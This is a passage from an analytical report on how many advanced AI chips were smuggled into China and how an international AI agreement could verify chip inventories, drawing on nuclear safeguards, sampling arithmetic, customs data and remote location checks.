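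American enforcement is also short of staff and money. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Its enforcement budget in 2024 was $55 million, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases alone. A better-funded agency would presumably have discovered more, so the rate partly reflects how hard anyone has looked. Such rates may not carry over to a government evading an agreement.

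Open records reveal very little smuggling without investigators. C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 per chip, that is roughly 430 chips. With the 56 chips that C4ADS found in Chinese purchasing records, the total is fewer than 500, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 physical chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

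A single detection rate also doesn't account for the difference between large and small smugglers. Suppose investigators discover half of what large schemes move but only a tenth of what small dealers move. After the same discounts, the two large cases would imply about 260,000 H100e and the ten small ones about 230,000. The total would be around 490,000, somewhat less than the simplified figure for a uniform rate of 25%. But nearly half of it would come from small dealers, whose cases make up only a tenth of the alleged total.

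Serial numbers could replace some of this guesswork. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two separate samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and the same method could work for chips if their serial numbers were compared. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 chips to the Supermicro case and about 24,000 to a *Financial Times* investigation of sales inside China in mid-2025. If 12,000 chips were in both groups, the estimated total would be about 160,000 (80,000 × 24,000 ÷ 12,000). If only 2,400 were, it would be 800,000. The method assumes that the two samples are independent, which is doubtful here because journalists and prosecutors both tend to notice the biggest sellers. Nobody outside the investigations knows the overlap, and Epoch AI says only that Supermicro's products came up repeatedly in the newspaper's report.

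### Starting from the market inside China

Epoch AI's second model, based on resale, borrows the CNAS approach. For 2024 it uses the same range of 38 to 150 vendors. For 2025 it widens the range to 20 to 200, because fewer reporters counted vendors that year. It assumes each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For the months when the H20 was banned, it allows annual rates of up to about 40,000 chips per vendor, because the *Financial Times* reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

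Some buyers import chips without going through a dealer. All the diversion cases known so far involved middlemen, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle most of the trade, with a median of 82%, and scales up its total to include the rest. For 2024, the rough figure of 117,000 chips from 75 vendors becomes about 143,000.

The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The width of this interval depends on whether the vendors' sales rise and fall together. If each vendor's volume varied independently, good and bad years would largely cancel out across the 75 vendors and the total would look misleadingly precise, whereas nothing would cancel if a single draw set the volume for all of them. Epoch AI chose a middle option, in which all vendors are affected by the state of the market but their sales also vary individually.

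Both models estimate the same chips, so Epoch AI averages their results instead of adding them. It takes a draw from each model, averages the two with more weight on the diversion model, and repeats this many times. The median of these averages is 660,000, which is closer to the higher of the two models' medians, even though the other model gets more weight. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, and a very large draw from either model pulls the average up.

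Averaging also narrows the interval, since the result is very low only when both draws are low. The two models share some evidence, which weakens the case for narrowing, because their errors are less likely to cancel than those of independent measurements. Five cases appear on both lists, and the chips in the *Financial Times* investigation may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment. If only one model is about right, it would make more sense to draw from one or the other each time. The lower end of the interval would then fall between 180,000 and 230,000 H100e, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. A cautious planner would use that wider range.

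The three groups' figures are as follows, with the conversions to H100e by Epoch AI except in ChinaTalk's own total.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
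| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | both years | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million |

The groups disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were the faster Blackwells, so its average smuggled chip is worth 1.7 H100e, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk. With Epoch AI's mix, ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips would equal about 370,000 H100e, and the gap between the two estimates for that year would shrink by more than a third.

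The agreement among the three estimates isn't strong confirmation, because they are closely related. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS one, and all three relied on many of the same newspaper investigations. If the press has badly misjudged the number or size of the dealers, all three will be wrong in the same direction.

### What customs records add

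Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

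The difference is $3.2 billion. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing capacity, that would equal about 180,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. If importers declared the black-market prices they paid, which could be up to twice as high, it would equal only about 90,000 H100e.

Mirror statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but this can't explain a sixfold difference. A more plausible explanation is that the two countries recorded the route differently. China might list a server made in Malaysia as an import from Malaysia even if it came through Hong Kong, while Malaysia would list the same server as an export to Hong Kong. Some goods also pass through free-trade zones without entering the export figures, and the category includes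 ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China. Epoch AI therefore says only that the data are "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The gap is plausible given how many chips Malaysia was importing. Its GPU imports were $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which drew on Taiwanese government figures. The $3.2 billion is 28% of imports over those sixteen months, and a smaller share of the two-year total. On these numbers, most of the chips that reached Malaysia either stayed there or left by routes this comparison doesn't cover.

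The trade gap shouldn't be added to the alleged cases, because some servers may be in both. The chips are legal to sell in China, so an importer there has less reason than the exporter to hide them from customs. An inspectorate with access to China's import files could look for the names of the companies that received the servers, which published trade totals don't include.

### Cases since April 2026

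New cases keep appearing, though none is on the scale of the Supermicro case. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* puts the servers in the California case of October 2026 at over $300 million. That comes to about 17,000 H100e, using the ratio of H100e to dollars in the Supermicro case.

In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers, or 57%, entered China, according to EconoTimes. If each server holds eight chips and a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the B200, those 74 servers would add about 1,500 H100e. This is one of the few cases in which an indictment distinguishes between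 what the accused tried to send and what arrived.

Together these two cases would add less than 7% to Epoch AI's list of allegations. Some of the shipments may also have taken place in 2026, after the period its estimate covers.

Chinese documents suggest that demand remains strong. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures, which found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings, power systems and projects that are still only plans, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. It also measures something different from the Malaysian trade gap, which happens to be the same size.

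Nvidia hasn't supplied a total either. At a Senate committee hearing on 3 December 2026, senators pressed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on how many chips had gone to China. He told them that smugglers were moving the company's chips and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examines the questions the hearing left unanswered.

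### Shares of the world's chips and of China's

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips was equal to about 3.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of about 1.5% to 8%. ChinaTalk's median was 2.3%. Uncertainty about the world total matters much less than uncertainty about smuggling. If the total were 10% larger or smaller, Epoch AI's median would be 3.0% or 3.7%, whereas the top of its 90% interval is more than five times the bottom.

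Assuming the world's stock reaches about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, the smuggled share would fall to 1.3% if no more chips were smuggled after the period the estimate covers. It would be 2.3% if another 480,000 H100e were smuggled, the same as in 2025, and about 3.7% if smuggling grew 2.5-fold, in line with chip sales. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced smuggling.

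Smuggled chips make up a much larger part of China's computing capacity. Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. Adding the median estimate to that makes smuggled chips 36% of the total. The share is 20% at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 58% at the high end.

Grunewald and Fist estimated a far smaller share for 2024. Their median was 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1–40%, and 6% of its inference capacity. One reason is that they also counted a large stock of Huawei chips made from processor dies that TSMC had produced in Taiwan. If Huawei had more chips than Epoch AI believes, the smuggled share would be smaller for the same number of smuggled chips.

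### What the totals leave out

The largest omission is computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates it at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this its most uncertain figure. Including rented chips brings the capacity available to China to 2.8 million H100e and reduces ChinaTalk's smuggled share to 16%. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, American rules generally permitted such rentals. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing capacity to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster. Chips sent to such a data centre without a licence would breach export controls without entering China, and no existing estimate would count them.

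All three estimates also cover only China. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is small compared with the Chinese total but larger than most cases on Epoch AI's list.

The totals also don't measure how many of the chips still work. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. An inspector would still have to find the broken chips, or proof that they were destroyed.

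The smuggling estimates leave out another leak, the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, because the finished chips count as Huawei's own production. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC produced 2 to 3 million of these dies, enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million Ascend 910C chips after packaging losses. TSMC has been under investigation over its part in this. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, those chips would equal 580,000 to 860,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled.

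## Inventory audits: how small a gap inspectors could find

Estimates of smuggling depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Inspectors with the right to enter sites could count chips directly, much as nuclear inspectors have long checked stocks of uranium and plutonium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the nuclear system, in which each government declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep them under surveillance.

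### Balancing the nuclear books

At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what it does contain. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and has 118 kg left, its MUF is 2 kg. A gap like this can arise without anyone taking plutonium, because every number in the equation is a measurement with some error, and plutonium also sticks to pipes and ends up in waste.

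The IAEA judges such gaps against the bomb-sized amount mentioned earlier, which it calls a significant quantity. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

In a large plant, the measurement error can be many times the significant quantity of 8 kg. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. An error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If that is the standard error, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing a loss with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the smallest loss they can detect is about 3.3 standard errors, or 260 kg. Taking inventory more often helps, because less plutonium passes through in each period.

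The largest published gap is in the US weapons programme. The US Department of Energy reported in *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996) that the country had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since 1944 and had 99.5 tonnes left. Weapons tests, waste and other known causes explained most of the difference, but 2.8 tonnes remained as "inventory differences", the department's newer name for MUF. That is 2.5% of the total and equals 350 significant quantities, so the department's records could not have ruled out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The department attributed the gap to measurement uncertainty, plutonium left in equipment, spills and recording errors.

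### Items with serial numbers

Chips are much easier to count than materials that can dissolve or stick to pipes, because they are discrete and each has a serial number. If a company's records list 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,990, the inspectors can use the serial numbers to identify the missing ten. Measurement error could therefore be close to zero, even for a stock of millions.

Most remaining errors are mistakes or lies, such as a record that a chip was scrapped when it wasn't, or that it was sold to a company that never received it. Repairs also complicate the records, because the manufacturer may send back a different chip with a new serial number.

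Items can also be fakes, as the servers that Supermicro's compliance staff counted allegedly were. Inspectors learn little by checking only the outside of a server or its label. A more convincing test is to switch the chip on and have it answer a challenge using a secret key installed at the factory, which a dummy would not have. Baker lists tampering with chips at known locations as a separate threat from moving chips to undeclared sites.

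Smugglers may also remove genuine chips after an inspection. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 2,400 chips. According to a press account quoted by Epoch AI, the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment properly installed. American authorities have also uncovered schemes in which smugglers removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. An audit shows where a chip was on one day, so inspectors need to be able to return at short notice.

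### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Suppose a country declares N chips and a fraction f of them is absent. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − f. If inspectors pick n chips independently, the probability that all of them are present is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of finding at least one absence is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

For this to reach 95%, (1 − f)^n must fall to 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f), or about 3 ÷ f when f is small. The formula is approximate because inspectors wouldn't check the same chip twice, but the error is small unless they check a large part of the stock. The table below applies the formula to a stock of 20 million chips.

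| Share absent | Chips absent | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These are small numbers for an international inspectorate. The formula doesn't include the size of the stock, so 299 checks are as informative about 20 million chips as about 100,000. Stock size does matter if inspectors are looking for a fixed number of missing chips, because that number is a smaller share of a larger stock. Finding a gap of 20,000 chips takes about 3,000 checks in a stock of 20 million and about 30,000 in a stock of 200 million.

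The formula also assumes that inspectors will raise an alarm over a single missing chip. But if 0.5% of chips are away for repair or wrongly recorded, a sample of 2,995 will turn up about 15 absences even when nobody is cheating. A state that hid another 0.1% would add only three more, which is within the normal variation. To tell 0.6% from 0.5% by statistics alone, with the 95% and 5% standards used in the plutonium example, inspectors would need a sample of nearly 60,000, about twenty times as large. They could instead follow up each absence until someone produces the chip or proof of what happened to it. That seems manageable with 15 absences, and inspectors of liquid plutonium don't have that option.

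Chips usually come eight to a server, and a cheat would probably remove whole servers, so inspectors would learn little more from checking all eight chips in a server than from checking one. They should therefore spread 299 checks across 299 servers rather than check every chip in 38. Some fake chips may also pass the test. If half of them do, the inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299 to find a 1% gap.

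*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes sampling of this kind to verify rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. Inspectors would compare the records from a random sample of chips with the training runs the owner had declared. By the same arithmetic, if a developer used 10,000 of a million declared chips for a secret run, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need a larger sample if some of those chips had saved no usable record of the run. They would also confirm that the sampled chips were where the owner said they were. The plan includes monitoring the chip supply chain as well, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

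Baker estimates that inspections limited to large-scale AI development in data centres would have direct costs similar to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation inspections. Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have accepted this for nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker thinks that methods for checking chips without exposing their owners' data and software still need substantial research.

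### Chips that never entered the books

An inventory audit checks only declared chips, so it can't find chips that a country never declared. Suppose a country has 1.2 million chips, declares 1 million and hides the other 200,000. If every declared chip is in its place, inspectors will find nothing wrong whether they check 299 of them or all 1 million. In the formula, f is the share of *declared* chips that are absent, which here is zero and would still be zero if the country had hidden 10 million chips.

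Inspectors would be much more likely to find the gap if they drew their sample from the manufacturers' sales records. If those records showed that all 1.2 million chips had gone to that country, one in six would be missing from the declaration, and 17 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In this example, using a more complete list helps far more than checking more chips. Inspectors with both lists could identify the missing chips by comparing serial numbers, before visiting anyone.

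An audit would also detect smuggled chips, but only as chips missing from the dealer who had bought them. Chips from a secret factory would not be on any list, so inspectors could not sample them.

Baker writes that the IAEA's earlier nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. Inspectors now also use tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspicious sites, and newer agreements make it politically easier to visit them. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest system, but an undiscovered programme would not appear in that record.

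### Megaspeed

The largest public dispute over a chip inventory concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the gap of roughly 50,000 GPUs. It operates data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. More than half of the chips were Blackwells.

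The nuclear equation can be applied to Megaspeed, which started with no chips, received at least 136,000 and has no publicly known outgoing shipments. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites give a closing stock of about 86,000, so the "MUF" is about 50,000, or 37% of the chips Megaspeed received. Instrument error could not explain a gap of that size. If Nvidia had sampled randomly from a complete list of the imported chips, seven checks would have been enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one that wasn't at the catalogued sites.

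The chips may have been in storage, which is one of several innocent explanations and the one Nvidia gives. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found.

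Timing may also account for part of the gap. Malaysian records show that at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips reached Megaspeed in November 2025. If these are in the import total but arrived after Nvidia's count, they would explain about 35% of the gap. Megaspeed may also have moved chips between Malaysia and Indonesia, and adding the two countries' imports would count those chips twice. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks, so any mistake in converting these to GPUs would also change the gap.

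Other evidence makes Nvidia's account harder to accept. Nvidia had told American officials that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the discrepancy. Stanciuc also reports Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia, in figures it gave officials, had undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners by 50,000.

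If those are the same 50,000 chips, that would explain how Nvidia could find everything in its place. An auditor who visits every site and finds every chip on the list will report no gap, even if the list omits 50,000 chips. The gap appeared only when reporters compared the audit with customs records, which neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed had compiled.

The November shipment also suggests that a chip designer can stop its own sales without controlling what its partners deliver. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. Yet GB300 chips worth about $787 million arrived that November. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's suppliers apparently included Aivres, a server maker, as well as Nvidia.

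The US government has had access to some of these records for over a year. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Federal agents inspected the company the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed in November 2026. Singapore is also investigating. The 50,000 chips have still not been publicly explained, a year after Nvidia said it had found them. An international inspectorate would need a deadline for producing missing chips, or the owner could leave a gap unresolved indefinitely.

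### Checking a chip's location remotely

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorized locations, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

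The time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the answer 2 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 400 km, so the chip is no more than 200 km away. Someone could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer as long as only that chip can produce the answer. A reply from the southern tip of China, about 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds.

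The method can usually show which country a chip is in, but it is too imprecise to distinguish between nearby buildings. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip is in South-East Asia and not in China. But Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are within 20 miles of each other, as are many data centres in the same city. Inspectors would still have to visit to find out whether a chip was in a declared building or an undeclared one across town. Nvidia apparently plans physical checks as well, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

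Remote checks can cover every connected chip every day, which no team of inspectors could do. Inspectors could then concentrate their visits on the chips that didn't respond. Some of those would have a legitimate reason, such as being in storage, under repair or on a network cut off from the internet for security. Military users in particular might refuse to connect theirs. If 1% of 20 million chips were offline at any time, inspectors would have 200,000 to account for, so they would probably have to check only a sample of those too.

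Fleet Intelligence currently runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, only about 0.5% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start. The requirement is also a commercial condition that an American company sets for its foreign customers, so a treaty inspectorate would need its own access to the results.

### American law on location checks

No American law yet requires exported AI chips to report where they are. According to Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department's November 2026 licensing rule covers exports to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries, as well as transfers within them. Exporters who use the exception for American-owned buyers must report those transactions. This should leave a record when a chip changes hands inside Malaysia, for example, which would help fill in the "shipments" term of the equation but wouldn't confirm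 where the chip actually is.

The Chip Security Act would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed its requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures, though they never put this in writing.

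By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and site audits, company attestations or location signals would each be enough. An attestation is only the owner's word, so it would do little against false records. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. The sampling formula has the same weakness, because it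 holds only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will ask to see.

The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement would cover chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's capacity. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the bill, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". That would help enforce export controls, but an international agreement would also need to locate chips inside each country, including the United States.

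## Models of a state hiding chips from an agreement

Random checks can't find chips that a government has kept off every list, so the designers of an agreement need to estimate how many it could keep off. Nobody has observed this kind of cheating, so the only evidence is past chip smuggling and a few explicit guesses about what a determined government could do. The most developed guess comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, count each other's chips and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040.

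### From smuggling to treaty evasion

By the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips equal to about 3.3% of the world's stock into China, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. A government hiding chips from inspectors would have advantages over these smugglers. It could simply leave chips already in the country off its declaration, while smugglers had to find chips abroad, pay a premium for them and get them across a border. It also runs the customs service and the police who might otherwise investigate.

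A government also has the means to conceal its sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that it could hide the extra cooling at a site with 5,000 chips fairly easily. They also cite an estimate that the performance per watt of new chips improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site that draws 6 megawatts with H100s would need less than 1.5 megawatts for the same capacity with chips three years newer.

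Time to prepare would also help a state hide chips. Treaty talks can take years, and inspectors have no right to count chips until the talks end. A government that expects an agreement can start setting chips aside before its first declaration is due.

China could also add chips from its own factories to a hidden stock. Reuters reported that former ASML engineers in China had completed a prototype of the machine that prints the finest circuits. The Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. But chips go through thousands of manufacturing steps, so a secret production line would be much harder to build and staff than a secret warehouse.

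Other differences would make evasion harder than smuggling. Smugglers depend on dealers in countries that have had little reason to stop them. Under an agreement, those countries would presumably report sales to the inspectorate, and China would have to open its import records. Inspectors could install cameras in chip factories and count components at each stage of production. A cheating state would then have to rely mainly on the chips it had set aside at the start, which would gradually wear out.

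A government hiding chips would also risk heavier penalties than the prison sentence a smuggler faces. The agreement could collapse, and sanctions or even an attack on the government's data centres could follow. It would need many people to build and run the hidden sites, any of whom might talk. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, suggests whistleblower programmes for this reason.

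Scher and Thiergart's argument that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips applies to a single cluster. Hiding 500,000 H100s this way would take 100 sites. If each site had a 1% chance of discovery per year, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 stayed hidden would be 37% after one year and about 1 in 23,000 after ten. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the chance that all 100 stayed hidden for ten years would be 37%. Nobody knows the real figure, and the discoveries wouldn't be independent, since one defector from the project's headquarters could reveal every site.

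A state that hid its chips at fewer, larger sites would have fewer places to protect, but each would be easier to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although hiding the larger one would be difficult.

The same survey gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that inspectors could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could be that large only if one actor held all of these chips. A state might still hide more than this by ordering a company to hand over chips whose ownership is well known.

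One researcher behind *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. That range is 0.05% to 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025.

AI chips are probably the only hidden hardware that matters for now, because no government could secretly enlist enough phones and computers to train a frontier model without them. *AI 2040* estimates that training one such model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The largest successful training run spread over scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips.

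### The *AI 2040* estimate

In the scenario, the two countries take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors would find the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

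The scenario estimates, with an 80% interval, that China could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity in hidden chips when the deal starts. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. If the interval's tails are equal, there is a one-in-ten chance that the share would be higher than 1.4%.

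The estimate covers the chips China could obtain without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American officials might still have strong suspicions about some of them. If they were willing to act on suspicion, China could safely hide fewer chips than estimated.

The median is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the chips later. The scenario also includes a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. The table compares these figures with the scenario's world stock of 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

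| Figure in *AI 2040* | Share of the world's stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the Chinese branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median before later detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Top of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

The median of 1.5 million H100e is rather high for this interval. Estimates of this kind usually have a long upper tail, which would put the median nearer 0.37% of the world's stock, or about 750,000 H100e. The median may instead be based on the larger stock in 2030, when the agreement takes full effect. If the stock had reached 400 million H100e by then, 1.5 million would be close to 0.37% of it, and the top of the interval would be 5.6 million H100e, twice the figure in the table. Anyone using the estimate to design an agreement would therefore need to check which year's stock it refers to.

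The estimates imply that a prepared government would divert a smaller share of a year's sales than private smugglers did in 2025, though a larger number of chips. Smugglers took about 3.6% of the capacity sold in 2025 (480,000 of roughly 13 million H100e). If the world's stock grows at a steady rate from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later, about 107 million will be sold in the last of those years. The median diversion of 1.5 million H100e would be 1.4% of those sales, and even 2.8 million would be only 2.6%.

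That prediction depends on much better American enforcement. *Introducing Plan A* explicitly assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart it. In reality, American export enforcement is short of staff and money. If diversion stayed at 3.6% of sales, a year of it would yield about 3.9 million H100e, or 1.9% of the scenario's stock. This is above the top of the interval, even without counting chips smuggled in earlier years.

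In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a simpler reason to expect a small hidden share. Around 99% of AI-relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% of the scenario's total would be 2 million H100e, more than the median diversion. But a government that planned ahead could hide more than this by taking chips out of large data centres, or by ordering chips for such a site and installing them elsewhere.

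The estimate covers only Chinese evasion, although China would have the same worry about the United States. China has about 9% of the world's computing capacity, including smuggled chips, so it would have to hide about 15% of its chips to reach 1.4% of the world total. The United States has about 72% and could reach the same amount by hiding less than 2% of its own. If these shares still hold in 2029, Chinese inspectors would need to check American declarations far more precisely than American inspectors would need to check Chinese ones.

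The authors say they remain substantially uncertain about covert projects and had different intuitions about them while writing. They think further work could improve the analysis considerably. They worry more about covert projects if the agreement comes late, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, because a small hidden stock of chips would then be more useful.

### Why the scenario's hidden project is smaller than the median

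The covert project in the Chinese branch has a third of the median capacity, possibly because the two figures describe different stages. The median is the capacity China could have when the deal begins, before inspectors have spent years looking for it, while the branch follows a project that survives the search.

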